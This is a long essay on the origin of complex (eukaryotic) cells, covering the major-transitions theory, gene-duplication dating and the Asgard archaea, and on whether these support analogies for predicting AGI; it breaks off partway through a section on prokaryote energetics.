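# Evolutionary transitions as analogies for AI development: the origin of complex cells and the limits of the comparison for predicting AGI

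## What biologists mean by a major transition, and why AI is compared with one

A major evolutionary transition is a rare change in how living things store and pass on hereditary information, or in what counts as an individual. A standard example is the origin of complex cells, which make up all animals, plants and fungi. They appeared more than a billion years after life began. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) use that long delay, and the complexity that followed, as a model for how machines might reach artificial general intelligence (AGI). Definitions of AGI vary, but here it means an AI system that can do nearly all the cognitive work people can do. Whether the model is useful depends on how and why complex cells arose.

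Prokaryotes, which are either bacteria or archaea, are cells without a nucleus. Eukaryotes are organisms whose cells have a nucleus, which holds most of the genes, and other internal compartments. Most eukaryotic cells contain mitochondria, which supply energy, and many plant cells also contain chloroplasts, which carry out photosynthesis. Both descend from free-living prokaryotes that came to live inside other cells, as Turney (2018) recounts in *Conditions for Major Transitions in Biological and Cultural Evolution*. Endosymbiosis is the term for one organism living inside another. According to ASU News' *New research on the emergence of the first complex cells challenges orthodoxy* (2022), cellular life emerged about 3.5 billion years ago and simple cells dominated the planet long afterwards; all living plants and animals descend from one later ancestor, the last eukaryotic common ancestor.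 The changes that led from prokaryotes to that ancestor are called eukaryogenesis, and biologists still argue about their order.

Natural selection requires three conditions, which Turney takes from the philosopher Robert Brandon: members of a population vary, offspring resemble their parents, and some variants leave more offspring than others. Because the process has no foresight, a change that would be useful a million years later spreads by selection only if it also benefits its carriers in the meantime.

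A modern AI model also comes out of a search, but people set the search up. They choose an architecture (the plan by which simple computing units connect), a body of data, and an objective, which is a formula that scores the model's error as a single number, L. The model's behaviour depends on its parameters, often many billions of numbers, which start at random values. The model makes a prediction, for instance of the next fragment of a text, and the objective scores it. Calculus then gives the direction in which a small change to each parameter would lower L, and the training program moves every parameter slightly that way: θ_new = θ_old − η∇L(θ_old), where θ stands for all the parameters, ∇L for the slope of L, and η for the size of the step. Engineers call this gradient descent, and a training run repeats it a great many times. Later stages of training use much the same method with other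 objectives, such as a reward for completed tasks. When people compare training with evolution, they call the search process the outer algorithm and whatever it finds the inner algorithm. Natural selection and gradient descent are outer algorithms, and the brains and trained models they produce are inner algorithms.

### The list of 1995 and its revision

In *The major evolutionary transitions*, Szathmáry and Maynard Smith (1995) argued that there is no theoretical reason to expect lineages to grow more complex over time, and no evidence that they do. Yet eukaryotic cells are more complex than prokaryotic ones, and animals are more complex than single-celled organisms. The two biologists proposed that a small number of unusual events, the major transitions, might account for the increase.

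Their book of the same year, *The Major Transitions in Evolution*, gave two criteria for recognising such an event, which Saberi (2025) separates in *How to Relate Major Transitions in Life and Cognition?* Under the individuality criterion, entities that could reproduce on their own before the event can afterwards reproduce only as parts of a larger whole. Under the information criterion, the event changes how organisms store information and transmit it across generations. The book listed eight transitions, and Szathmáry (2015) revised the list to seven in *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0*. The table's third column follows Saberi's reading of the individuality criterion.

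| Before | After | New kind of individual? | Place in the 2015 list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replicating molecules | Molecules in compartments (protocells) | Yes | Stays |
| Separate genes | Genes linked in chromosomes | Yes | Becomes a late phase of the protocell transition |
| RNA as both gene and enzyme | DNA as gene, protein as enzyme | No | Gives way to the origin of the genetic code, and with it the prokaryotic cell |
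| Prokaryotes | Eukaryotes | Yes | Stays |
| Asexual clones | Sexual populations | No | Becomes part of the eukaryotic transition |
| Single-celled eukaryotes | Animals, plants and fungi | Yes | Stays |
| Solitary animals | Colonies with non-reproducing castes | Yes | Stays |
| Primate societies | Human societies with language | No | Stays |
| Eukaryotes without plastids | Eukaryotes with plastids (such as chloroplasts) | Yes | New in 2015 |

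The linking of genes illustrates how a transition can be explained. Two linked genes take longer to copy than either does alone, but in Turney's summary of the argument, they can still outcompete separate genes if a protocell needs both to reproduce efficiently and holds only a few molecules. When such a protocell splits at random, a daughter may end up with one gene and without the other, and linkage prevents that loss. The advantage is immediate, so the explanation doesn't rely on the later usefulness of chromosomes.

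Szathmáry's revisions follow largely from an idea he took from the biologist Andrew Bourke, that a transition has three phases: higher-level units form, something maintains them, and further evolution transforms them. He removes the separate entry for sex because a mating pair does not become part of anything larger or give rise to further mating pairs. He includes sex in the origin of the eukaryotic cell instead, but leaves open whether this change is right. He adds an entry for plastids because they arrived much later than mitochondria, in a cell that was already fully eukaryotic. Plastids also show that such a merger can happen again. *Paulinella*, an amoeba-like organism, independently took in a photosynthetic bacterium about 60 million years ago by Szathmáry's figure, whereas nobody has found a cell that acquired a second kind of mitochondrion.

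The theory gives little reason to read the list as a ladder with people at the top. *Viruses and mobile elements as drivers of evolutionary transitions* points out that simpler organisms persist alongside the new kind. Okasha (2022) notes in *The Major Transitions in Evolution—A Philosophy-of-Science Perspective* that prokaryotes are still the most abundant organisms on Earth, and that the vast majority of their lineages have never gone through a transition. Average complexity can also rise without any underlying tendency towards complexity. Life cannot be simpler than some minimum, so a random walk that starts near the minimum will drift upwards on average, and Szathmáry accepts this as the null hypothesis. Multicellular life arose at least sixteen times by the count Okasha cites and more than twenty by Szathmáry's, but Okasha thinks the facts do not settle whether such a tendency exists,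 since almost any trend is compatible with a hidden drive or with its absence.

### Like units and unlike units

The term "major transition" covers two processes that often happen together but don't have to: the emergence of a new level of individuality and the emergence of a new inheritance system (Carmel, Shavit and colleagues, 2023, *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*). The origin of the eukaryotic cell arguably involved both. Cells that had lived separately became one cell, and its genome came to be divided among several compartments that work together, chiefly the nucleus and the mitochondria.

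A new inheritance system matters because of how much it can encode. Szathmáry distinguishes limited heredity, where there are far fewer possible types than individuals carrying them, from unlimited heredity, where there are far more possible types than individuals that could ever exist. A simple molecule that promotes its own formation may have a handful of variants that still work. A stretch of DNA 100 letters long has 4^100 possible sequences, or about 10^60. Human language is on the list for a similar reason, because people can use syntax to combine a finite vocabulary into an unbounded number of messages and pass them on.

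A transition in individuality is a change in which units that once reproduced separately come to reproduce only as parts of a larger whole. Bourke (2023), in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, defines an individual as a stable, physically distinct entity whose parts depend on one another, act together toward common reproductive ends, and conflict little. An ant colony may meet this definition, but a shoal of fish does not.

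In 1997 the biologist David Queller divided these transitions into two forms. In a fraternal transition similar units join, as when the cells descended from one fertilised egg make up an animal. In an egalitarian transition different units join, and the standard example is the eukaryotic cell. Queller's *Liberté, egalité, fraternité* describes what follows from this difference. Similar units gain at first from economies of scale and specialise later, whereas different units gain from division of labour at the outset, because each partner brings an ability that the other lacks. Similar units can also divide the work of reproduction, so that worker ants and skin cells leave it to others. Different units cannot do this, and Szathmáry's example is the lichen, a partnership of fungus and alga in which no fungal cell can ever give rise to an alga.

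The forces that hold the whole together also differ. West, Fisher and colleagues (2015), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality*, start from Hamilton's rule, by which help that reduces the helper's own reproduction can spread if rB − C > 0. Here C is the reproduction the helper loses, B is the reproduction the recipient gains, and r is the relatedness between them. Cells of a single clone have an r of 1, so help can spread whenever B is greater than C. Unrelated partners have an r of 0, so such help can spread only if something else returns the benefit to the helper. For example, a bacterium that passes from its host to the host's offspring gains more hosts for its own descendants by helping its host reproduce. Relatedness among the bacteria inside one host still matters, because it affects whether bacteria that don't help can prosper on the help of the others. But relatedness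 between the partners, the best-known explanation of how animal bodies hold together, does not explain the union of host and bacterium, although both are listed as major transitions.

### Whether the list describes one kind of event

Critics have complained since the 1990s that the entries on the list of major transitions do not belong together. O'Malley and Powell (2015), in *Major problems in evolutionary transitions*, take up this complaint and add that the theory omits crucial events, including the oxygenation of the Earth by living things and the acquisition of mitochondria and plastids. The neglect of mitochondria is surprising because the eukaryotic cell is one of the theory's main examples. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry deliberately left mitochondria out of their illustration of the differences between prokaryotes and eukaryotes because they thought the other distinctive structures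 most likely came first. By the time O'Malley and Powell wrote, Szathmáry had given plastids an entry and made the mitochondrion one phase of the eukaryotic transition. In their view, this revision only reinforced a deeper disagreement about what a theory of transitions should explain. They would emphasize metabolism, the chemistry by which organisms obtain and use energy and materials, but they do not claim that this would unify the list.

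*Early evolution without a tree of life* puts the 1995 list next to two others, and the differences show how much such lists depend on who makes them. The biochemist Nick Lane's ten great inventions of evolution include photosynthesis, sight, warm blood and death. The biologist Eugene Koonin's six transitions include the origins of viruses and of protein folds. The eukaryotic cell is the only entry on all three lists.

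Some months before O'Malley and Powell published, West and colleagues had proposed a narrower definition that kept only the transitions in individuality. Under this definition, the parts must be unable to reproduce except within the larger unit, and they must have so little conflict among them that biologists can reasonably treat the whole as one organism. Many impressive partnerships fail these two conditions. The cells of *Dictyostelid* slime moulds gather into a fruiting body in harsh environments, but they can live apart for many generations, and cheats prosper among them. Bean plants cooperate with the bacteria that fix nitrogen in their roots, but the plants can grow without the bacteria. Human societies fail both conditions. The definition also removes the genetic code, sex and language from the list of major transitions.

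The narrower category allows generalisations that a list mixing cells with genetic codes and grammar could hardly support. Full multicellularity, in which cells cannot go back to living alone, has arisen only where daughter cells stay attached after division, so that the group is a clone. Where separate cells come together to form a group, West and colleagues find only optional multicellularity, even when relatedness in the group is very high.

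Okasha also defends the restriction, partly because nobody has made clear what a change in "the way in which genetic information is transmitted" means, but mainly because a single theory might explain events of one kind. Herron (2020), in *What are the major transitions?*, would go further and add neglected events that meet the individuality criterion, which would also give biologists more cases from which to infer a trend. Szathmáry instead considers the double definition a strength, since a new individual often needs a new way to transmit information before it can be complete. Liver and nerve cells carry the same DNA, for example, so in a body with specialised tissues, a dividing liver cell must pass on its cell type as well as its DNA.

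Restricting major transitions to events that create new individuals does answer the objection that the category mixes different kinds of event. It still leaves out the rise of atmospheric oxygen, which created no new individual, and a defender can only reply that the category was never a ranking of importance. The narrow definition is also less useful to anyone interested in intelligence, because it excludes the origin of language and any reorganisation of the brain. The origins of the eukaryotic cell and the human mind then belong to different classes of event, and conclusions about the cell can't be applied to the mind without a further argument.

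### Transitions in cognition

Some researchers have tried to draw up a separate list of transitions for minds. Barron, Halina and Klein (2023) argue in *Transitions in cognitive evolution* that most of these attempts go wrong by picking out an impressive ability, such as language or symbol use. If the ability was useful when it arose, ordinary natural selection explains it, and calling it a transition adds nothing. But selection leaves the origin of an ability unexplained if it was useful only for what it later made possible, because evolution does not plan ahead. People may also choose abilities because they make humans special.

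They look instead for changes in the computational architecture of nervous systems, meaning the basic operations, memory and routes of control available for building any mental process. They count a change as a transition if it alters which abilities can evolve afterwards. They identify five architectures. The hydra has a decentralised nerve net. The flatworm has a centralised system, in which signals run mostly one way from sense organs through a brain to the body. Insects have a recurrent brain, in which the output of a process feeds back into earlier stages. Vertebrates and some molluscs have a laminated brain, with many such loops running in parallel. Humans have a reflective brain, which can modify its own flow of control. Each architecture could have spread through ordinary selection for efficiency or robustness. The recurrent brain, for example, keeps a signal active over time, which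 supports a working memory that lets an animal connect two events moments apart.

Gabora and Smith (2018) divide the record differently. *Two Cognitive Transitions Underlying the Capacity for Cultural Evolution* concentrates on human ancestors and identifies two transitions, first in how much detail memory encodes about events and later in the ability to shift between focused and associative thought. Saberi argues that cognitive transitions, however they are listed, are a separate category from the major transitions in life, not a subset of them.

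Barron and colleagues' list is attractive for comparison with AI because it concerns information processing, and they note that the idea of a computational architecture could apply to systems other than nervous systems. But the biological architectures arose through selection and then constrained what could evolve next, while engineers can replace an AI architecture whenever they have a better one. The list also includes no merger of independent organisms, so it doesn't directly support an argument from the eukaryotic cell to AI.

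### Four claims about AI, and a test for them

Four separate claims about AI draw on this biology. Writers often conflate them, although evidence for one may be irrelevant to another.

The threshold claim is that capability changes little until some condition is in place and then jumps, as cellular complexity supposedly did once eukaryotes existed. This matters to the dispute about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Szathmáry calls the divide between prokaryotes and eukaryotes "the biggest known evolutionary discontinuity", but a wide gap between living groups doesn't establish that there was a jump, because it can also result from a slow change whose intermediate forms all died out. *Thermodynamics of evolution and the origin of life* treats major transitions as phase transitions in the physicist's sense, comparable to the freezing of water.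 Under the same formalism, the spread of every beneficial mutation is also a transition, on a much smaller scale, so the label alone is not evidence that a particular change was abrupt.

The improbability claim is that general intelligence is very unlikely to arise, or very hard to reach. It draws on the idea that the eukaryotic cell was a hard step, an event so improbable that its expected waiting time is far longer than the time a planet stays habitable. Eukaryotes arrived late and share a single common ancestor, which seems to fit this idea. However, an observation selection effect makes this evidence harder to interpret. Observers can exist only where every step needed to produce them succeeded, so they will find that those steps succeeded in their own past however unlikely the steps were. Even a sound estimate of the odds for the eukaryotic cell would describe blind variation in populations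 of microbes, not a laboratory working toward a goal.

The cost claim is that the computation evolution used sets an upper bound on the computation AGI requires. The reasoning is that evolution produced human intelligence, so a search on the same scale should be enough. One can try to express that scale in FLOP, the single arithmetic operations developers count to measure the computation used in training a model. The cost claim is hard to reconcile with the improbability claim. If Earth needed extraordinary luck, a search on the scale of Earth's would usually fail, and the bound would have to include the searches on all the planets where they failed. Anyone who makes both claims has to say how much luck was involved.

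The merger claim is that capability comes from joining simpler units, as host and bacterium together became something neither had been. Many copies of one model working on a task resemble the like units of a fraternal transition, and the first gain to expect from them is scale. A language model paired with a separate program that checks proofs is closer to the egalitarian case, since each part does something the other cannot. Neither arrangement is yet a transition in individuality, which requires that the parts can no longer reproduce separately, not only that they are useful together. Carmel and colleagues describe a proposal by the biologist Paul Rainey that people and AI might one day form a single higher-level organism. This is a claim about a future transition, not an inference from a past one.

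The same test applies to all four claims. A property of a biological transition carries over to AI only if the mechanism that produced it is also present in AI. Biologists compare transitions with each other in much the same way. The philosopher Brett Calcott, whose argument Saberi reports, compares the resemblance between transitions to the resemblance between traits that separate species evolved independently in response to the same physical constraint. An inference from one transition to another is then only as good as the constraint they share. High relatedness helps explain both the animal body and the honeybee colony, so a result about one may well hold for the other. But high relatedness can't explain how an unrelated host and bacterium stayed together.

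A mechanism shared by evolution and AI supports a prediction only if it is described specifically enough to explain the predicted property. Natural selection and gradient descent can both be described as searches that improve a result by small steps, but almost nothing follows from that description, because such searches can be fast or slow, smooth or jerky, and can use few resources or ruinously many. Okasha has a similar worry within biology, that principles general enough to fit every transition may be too coarse to explain any one of them. According to one proposal, for example, prokaryotes stayed simple because they had too little energy available per gene, and mitochondria removed the shortage. If this is right, it gives a reason to expect a plateau and then a jump in AI only where a comparable shortage holds models back and some comparable acquisition would end it. Without such a shortage,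 other resemblances between cells and computers would not support the prediction.

A claim that fails the test may still be true, but the evidence for it would have to come from AI systems themselves. AI capability could jump for reasons unrelated to cells, and AGI could require few or many resources, regardless of how many evolution used.

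## Genome and fossil evidence on how the eukaryotic cell was assembled

The last common ancestor of all living eukaryotes was already a complex cell. It had a nucleus, mitochondria, a cytoskeleton (a network of protein filaments that shapes a cell and moves material through it) and an endomembrane system (internal compartments that make, sort and digest material). Biologists usually work out the order in which traits evolved by comparing living species that have some of them with species that have others. Blackstone (2016), in *An Evolutionary Framework for Understanding the Origin of Eukaryotes*, points out that this method fails for the major eukaryotic traits because the common ancestor probably had all of them.

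Some living single-celled eukaryotes have no ordinary mitochondria, but genetic evidence shows that their ancestors had mitochondria and later lost or reduced them. Biologists once thought these organisms were survivors of an earlier stage. A more recent proposal was that one such group, the Metamonada, went through a separate merger. If so, their genomes should contain hardly any genes from the bacterial group that gave rise to mitochondria. *Phylogenetic ancestry of Metamonada proteins points to a common origin of mitochondria* reports that a search of the proteins inferred for the group's ancestor found a few gene families from those bacteria, all of them missing from the one subgroup with no trace of mitochondria. This fits a single merger shared by all eukaryotes, with no known living lineage branching off before it.

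Eukaryotes' genes for respiration resemble those of alphaproteobacteria, a large group of bacteria, while their genes for copying DNA and building proteins resemble those of archaea. According to *Gene ancestries reveal diverse microbial associations during eukaryogenesis* (Bernabeu, Manzano-Morales and colleagues, 2026), the current consensus is that an alphaproteobacterium came to live inside a host descended from the Asgard archaea.

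### What the Asgard archaea added

Before 2015, the common ancestor of eukaryotes appeared to be a highly complex organism with no known simpler precursors. *Archaeal ancestors of eukaryotes* (2015) says this problem raised the "specter of irreducible complexity". Biologists then began to find early versions of eukaryotic systems scattered among archaea. *Asgard archaea* (Schleper and Rodrigues-Oliveira, 2026) describes the most important find, which came from mud near Loki's Castle, a hydrothermal vent field in the Atlantic. Asgard archaea seldom make up more than a few per cent of the microbes in a sample, but they made up over half in one layer of this sediment. Researchers could therefore piece together genomes from DNA in the sediment without growing the organisms. The genomes contained genes for actin (a main component of the eukaryotic cytoskeleton), for proteins that bend and cut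 membranes, and for a system that tags proteins for destruction.

A Japanese team published the first culture of an Asgard archaeon in 2020, after a long effort with an organism that takes 14 to 25 days to divide. Many researchers had expected internal compartments, but the cell was a small sphere with long, sometimes branching arms and no organelles. A second cultured species has an actin skeleton running through its body and arms, and its tubulin proteins can form thin microtubules, another main type of filament in eukaryotic cells. Both species depend on partner microbes that consume the hydrogen they give off. Their genes and cytoskeletons fill part of the gap between prokaryotes and eukaryotes, but nobody has yet grown an archaeon with a nucleus.

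Researchers disagree about how much of the eukaryotic genome came from this host. Tobiasson, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Dominant contribution of Asgard archaea to eukaryogenesis*, tested which prokaryotic group was most likely the closest relative of each ancient eukaryotic gene family. Across the 4,290 sets of genes with clear enough results, about half the statistical weight fell on Asgard archaea, and the alphaproteobacterial share was small and almost confined to the mitochondrion. Bernabeu and colleagues trace only about 3% of the ancestor's gene families to Asgard archaea and about 4% to alphaproteobacteria. Part of the difference arises because their percentages cover all the reconstructed ancestor's families, including the third for which they found no relatives outside eukaryotes, and count only assignments that pass strict thresholds. But the studies also disagree about proportions.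 Tobiasson, Luo and colleagues found a much larger contribution from the host than from the symbiont, while Bernabeu and colleagues found the two about equal.

A minority of researchers question the host's identity. Forterre (2025), in *Extensive lateral gene transfer between proto‐eukaryotes and Heimdallarchaeia suggests their close association*, examined the individual protein trees that others had combined to place eukaryotes inside the Asgard group. Less than half of these trees put eukaryotes next to their supposed closest relatives, and he attributes the resemblance to genes transferred between neighbouring organisms. The origin of the eukaryotic membrane is also unresolved. Archaea and bacteria build their membranes from chemically different lipids, and eukaryotes have the bacterial kind, so an archaeal host must have replaced its own membrane. Gradual replacement is possible, because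 engineered bacteria with mixed membranes can survive, though usually in worse health. Tobiasson and colleagues could not determine where the genes for the new membrane came from.

### What the oldest fossils show

Fossils set a latest possible date for the origin of eukaryotes but reveal very little about how it happened. The oldest widely accepted examples are microscopic and come from rocks about 1.78 billion years old in Australia and 1.64 billion years old in China (Kay, Spang and colleagues, 2025, *Dated gene duplications elucidate the evolutionary assembly of eukaryotes*). Most fossils from this early period are cysts, the tough resting stage of a cell. Palaeontologists classify the oldest ones as eukaryotes largely because their shapes imply an actin cytoskeleton. That inference is now weaker because archaea had actin first. The evidence is stronger for *Qingshania*, a multicellular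 fossil about 1.63 billion years old that seems to belong to the same broad group as plants, which would place it after the last common ancestor of living eukaryotes.

Possible older evidence of eukaryotes includes large hollow vesicles in South African rocks about 3.2 billion years old, but something else could have made them. Supposed chemical traces of eukaryotes in Australian rocks from the Archaean eon, which ended 2.5 billion years ago, now look like contamination. The fossil record does not show the nucleus or mitochondrion appearing, because soft internal structures rarely fossilise and a cyst looks much the same from outside whatever the cell inside it contained.

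### Dating the parts with duplicated genes

Biologists can use gene duplications to estimate when parts of the eukaryotic cell evolved, even though the intermediate forms are missing. A duplication is a copying error that leaves a genome with two versions of one gene. The two then change independently, and one may take on a new function. For example, ARP2 and ARP3, which allow actin filaments to branch, descend from duplicated actin genes. If both versions of a gene occur across the living eukaryotes, the duplication must have happened before their last common ancestor. The duplication appears as a fork in the gene's family tree, and biologists can estimate the fork's age.

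Gene trees cannot directly date the merger, because no fork marks when the bacterium began living inside its host. A gene of bacterial origin has a fork where the eukaryotic version separated from its nearest known bacterial relative, but the bacterium may have lived free for a long time after that. Gene duplications happened inside the lineages that were becoming eukaryotic, so they record changes in those lineages.

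The dates come from a molecular clock. Changes accumulate in a protein over time, and the number expected along a line of descent is d = r₁t₁ + r₂t₂ + …, where each t is the length of one period and each r is the rate of change during it. A strict clock assumes a constant r, while a relaxed clock lets r vary from branch to branch within statistical limits. Since the same d can result from fast change over a short time or slow change over a long one, the method requires some branching points whose ages are known from fossils. A computer then searches for combinations of rates and dates that fit both the sequences and the fossils, and gives a range of ages for every branching point.

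Kay and colleagues did this in two stages, because a single gene is too short to date well on its own. They first built a tree of archaea, bacteria and eukaryotes from 62 genes and dated it with 18 fossil calibrations. Eukaryotes appear twice in this tree, once through the genes they got from archaea and once through those they got from bacteria. The researchers required each split between eukaryotic groups to have the same age in both places. They then applied these dates to the trees of 135 duplicated gene families, 95 of archaeal and 40 of bacterial origin.

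In the resulting timeline, the host's lineage separated from its closest sampled archaeal relatives 3.05 to 2.79 billion years ago. The mitochondrion's lineage separated from its closest sampled bacterial relatives 2.37 to 2.13 billion years ago, and the last common ancestor of eukaryotes lived 1.80 to 1.67 billion years ago. These are some of the duplications in between:

| Part of the cell | Duplicated genes | Estimated age (billion years) |
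|---|---|---|
| Machinery for reading genes, now in the nucleus | RNA polymerase subunits | 2.91–2.34 |
| Branching actin filaments | ARP3 | 2.90–2.47 |
| Organisation of microtubules | Gamma-tubulin | 2.84–2.41 |
| Transport between internal membranes | STX5 | 2.83–2.38 |
| Digestive compartments | STX7 and STX12 | 2.63–2.04 |
| Import of proteins into the mitochondrion | TIM44 | 2.22–2.00 |

The mitochondrion cannot be older than the split between its lineage and other bacteria, and several of the host's gene duplications predate that split. On these dates, those duplications cannot have been responses to a mitochondrion. Kay and colleagues place the merger at about 2.2 billion years ago, when genes of alphaproteobacterial origin began to duplicate, including some whose products now work in the nucleus. By then, 85% of the duplications in archaeal genes had occurred. The team concludes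 that the cytoskeleton, membrane trafficking and the nucleus arose between 3.0 and 2.25 billion years ago, before the mitochondrion.

A duplication gives only the earliest date at which a gene copy could have begun its new job, and it may have begun much later. The evidence is weakest for the nucleus, because the genes for its pores have no known prokaryotic relatives and the method cannot date them. Kay and colleagues rely instead on genes whose products now work in the nucleus or have to enter it. Their abstract lists a nucleus among the host's features, but their conclusion allows for a "protonucleus", or merely for a cell that read its genes in one place and built proteins in another. Some living Asgard archaea seem to do that without a nucleus. The team also could not establish whether phagocytosis, the ability to swallow other cells, came before or after the mitochondrion, although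 many accounts of how the bacterium got inside the host depend on this.

The absolute dates are also less certain than the ranges in the table suggest. Earlier clock studies put the last common ancestor between 2.39 and 0.95 billion years ago, and the new dates for the two earlier splits are among the oldest proposed. The ages of the duplications depend partly on those splits, because the researchers didn't allow a gene of alphaproteobacterial origin to duplicate before its lineage existed. The order of events stayed the same when they varied the shape of the tree and the fossil calibrations.

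### The rival order, in which the mitochondrion came first

In the older rival account, the merger came first and triggered the other changes. The best-known version is the hydrogen hypothesis of 1998, in which the archaeal host lived on hydrogen given off by the future mitochondrion, and the two became inseparable before any nucleus existed. Supporters usually add that mitochondria supplied the energy for a large, complex cell. *Endosymbiotic selective pressure at the origin of eukaryotic cell biology* offers an argument that doesn't depend on energy, which is that the cell's internal organisation evolved to solve the problem of housing a partly independent organelle. That would explain why plastids, which arrived when the solutions were already in place, added no further compartments.

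Speijer (2026), in *Eukaryogenesis*, defends this order against Kay and colleagues. He objects that they infer a great deal from one type of analysis, and that oxygen could have skewed its results. Respiration turns some oxygen into reactive forms that damage DNA, about one molecule in 500 by the lowest estimate he cites. He argues that the archaeal host, unlike the bacterium, had not evolved with oxygen, so the merger would have exposed the host's genes to a burst of mutation and strong selection for repairs. The rate of change, r, would have risen steeply for a while. Fifty million years at ten times the normal rate produce as many changes as 500 million years at the normal rate, so a clock that underestimates the burst will make it look like a long history before the mitochondrion.

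Speijer's evidence that the merger was this violent is indirect. He cites earlier work showing that mitochondrial ribosomes and respiratory complexes gained about 75 new protein parts after the merger, which at first only compensated for mutations that had destabilised existing components. Nothing similar happened when cells acquired plastids. He also asks why the complex cells without mitochondria that supposedly lived for hundreds of millions of years left no descendants. The usual explanation is that cells with mitochondria outcompeted them, but this is less convincing if the mitochondrion contributed as little as the new timeline implies.

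This second point is weaker than it seems, because the rival order also lacks surviving intermediates. Nobody has found a cell that has mitochondria but no nucleus and whose ancestors never had a nucleus. On either account, the intermediates have gone extinct. The oxygen argument is harder to dismiss, and Kay and colleagues concede that rates of evolution probably varied in more complicated ways than any current method captures.

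In *Comparative analysis of mitochondrial proteomes across the tree of life*, Chen, Stefely and colleagues (2026) used a simpler measure. They divided the length of the branch leading up to the last common ancestor in each gene's tree by the typical length of the branches after it. A long relative length should mean that the gene entered the eukaryotic line early. Genes from the archaeal host had longer branches than genes from the bacterium, so the mitochondrion again appeared to have arrived late. The method also correctly placed plastids after mitochondria. Chen and colleagues then tested whether the difference arose because the bacterium's genome had evolved at a different rate from the host's. Mitochondrial proteins had shorter branches whether their genes came from the bacterium or elsewhere, which counts against that explanation.

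This only partly answers Speijer. The ratio equals (r_before/r_after) × (t_before/t_after), where "before" and "after" refer to the last common ancestor. If the host's genes went through a burst of change that ended before that ancestor lived, the first factor would be higher and those genes would look older than they are. Tobiasson and colleagues give another reason to distrust branch lengths. The proteins of the respiratory complexes presumably arrived together with the mitochondrion, yet their relative branch lengths differ by a factor of more than a hundred. The team suspects that foreign genes had to change a lot to fit their new surroundings. That bias would make the mitochondrion look too old, the opposite of the error Speijer has in mind.

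Tobiasson and colleagues still favour a late mitochondrion, because most of the cell's systems descend from Asgard genes and few from the bacterium's. This argument doesn't depend on a clock, but it doesn't fully settle the order either, because the host could have become complex in response to the bacterium by modifying its own genes. The third publication bears on Speijer's premise. In it, Schleper and Rodrigues-Oliveira note that some Heimdallarchaea, the Asgard archaea usually placed nearest to eukaryotes, have genes for respiring with oxygen. If the host could already respire with oxygen, it would have had some protection, although genes in living species are weak evidence about an ancestor that lived two billion years ago.

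Speijer acknowledges that a large majority of researchers in the field disagree with him and believe that a complex host took in the bacterium. The evidence favours their view, though much of it relies on branch lengths in gene trees and could share the same flaw. Speijer says he would be proved wrong by the discovery of an archaeon that has a nucleus and can swallow other cells.

### Whether eukaryotes only look special to eukaryotes

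Both sides assume that the origin of eukaryotes was extraordinary. In *Eukaryogenesis, how special really?* (2015), the biologists Austin Booth and W. Ford Doolittle question this. They argue that new discoveries are closing the gap between prokaryotes and eukaryotes, that other cases of organisms merging into new individuals raise the same theoretical problems, and that biologists have spent five decades proposing and rejecting explanations for the success of eukaryotes. They also argue that people, being eukaryotes themselves, choose measures of success that favor eukaryotes.

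The first argument has held up, although the Asgard archaea grown so far are simple inside. The new chronology gives the third some support, because the mitochondrion was a leading candidate for the feature that made eukaryotes what they are, and a late mitochondrion cannot explain the parts that came before it. Changing the measure shows the bias in the fourth. Eukaryotes rank first by body size or number of cell types but would rank much lower by tolerance of extremes or range of chemistry. Schleper and Rodrigues-Oliveira report archaea that divide at 122 °C and others that live at a pH of 0.7, and only archaea make methane biologically from carbon dioxide or small organic acids.

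Booth and Doolittle have a good case against treating eukaryotes as the summit of cellular life, but a weaker one against treating the eukaryotic cell as an unusual combination of features that needs explaining. *Archaeal ancestors of eukaryotes* describes early versions of eukaryotic systems scattered among archaea, but no known prokaryote combines an elaborate cytoskeleton with an endomembrane system, a nucleus and mitochondria. Bernabeu and colleagues could not match a third of ancestral gene families outside eukaryotes, which also suggests that the eukaryotic cell is unusual. However, some of those genes may have prokaryotic relatives that have changed beyond recognition, and any lineage that evolved alone for a billion years would acquire genes of its own.

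### One leap or a long accumulation

Kay and colleagues estimate that about 1.1 billion years passed between the host lineage's split from other archaea and the last common ancestor of eukaryotes. Duplications in the host's genes began early in that period, and the merger came 400 to 500 million years before its end. The 1.1 billion years is an upper limit on how long the assembly took, because the discovery of a closer archaeal relative would make the date of the split more recent. Even so, the estimate fits poorly with the idea that the eukaryotic cell arose in a single moment. The cell's origin looks sudden largely because the intermediates went extinct.

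This weakens the threshold claim about AI, because the cell is a doubtful precedent for the sudden arrival of AGI if its complexity built up over hundreds of millions of years. The precedent would be stronger if Speijer is right that a merger was followed by a relatively short burst of reorganisation. Anyone who cites the eukaryotic cell as an example of a sudden jump is therefore taking the minority side in an open dispute.

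AI also mostly lacks the gap in the record that makes the origin of complex cells look like a leap. Earlier models and their test results remain on record, so lost intermediates could not explain a jump in that record. Steady progress could still look like a leap, because people define AGI by the work that people can do, and a steadily improving system will cross that line on a particular date. This illusion resembles the bias that Booth and Doolittle describe.

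Even if the eukaryotic cell was assembled slowly, its function could still have improved suddenly. Gene trees can date the parts of a cell, but they can't measure how well the cell functioned at each stage. A host lineage that acquired a cytoskeleton and internal membranes over 700 million years might have gained little until the mitochondrion arrived, or it might have benefited at every step. To choose between these possibilities, biologists need a theory of what limited prokaryotes.

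## Models of why prokaryotes stayed simple

Bacteria have separately evolved many features of complex cells, including internal membranes, linear chromosomes, nucleus-like structures, giant size and symbionts living inside them. But Lane (2011) points out in *Energetics and genetics across the prokaryote-eukaryote divide* that no bacterium has accumulated them all. He asks why the nucleus did not evolve many times, as eyes did, if natural selection favoured each step. Some biologists answer that prokaryotes ran short of energy. A newer proposal is that the search for longer proteins became too hard.

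### The energy argument

Cells power much of their work with ATP, a small molecule that releases energy when an enzyme splits it. To make ATP by respiration, a cell pumps protons across a membrane and lets them flow back through an enzyme called ATP synthase. Most prokaryotes do this across their cell membrane, while eukaryotes do it across the inner membranes of their mitochondria. In *The energetics of genome complexity*, which the journal labelled a hypothesis, Lane and Martin (2010) argued that energy limits the size of prokaryotic genomes and that mitochondria removed the limit.

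If a bacterium becomes ten times wider without changing shape, its surface area grows 100-fold and its volume 1,000-fold. If ATP supply scales with surface area and demand scales with volume, each unit of volume gets a tenth of the ATP it got before.

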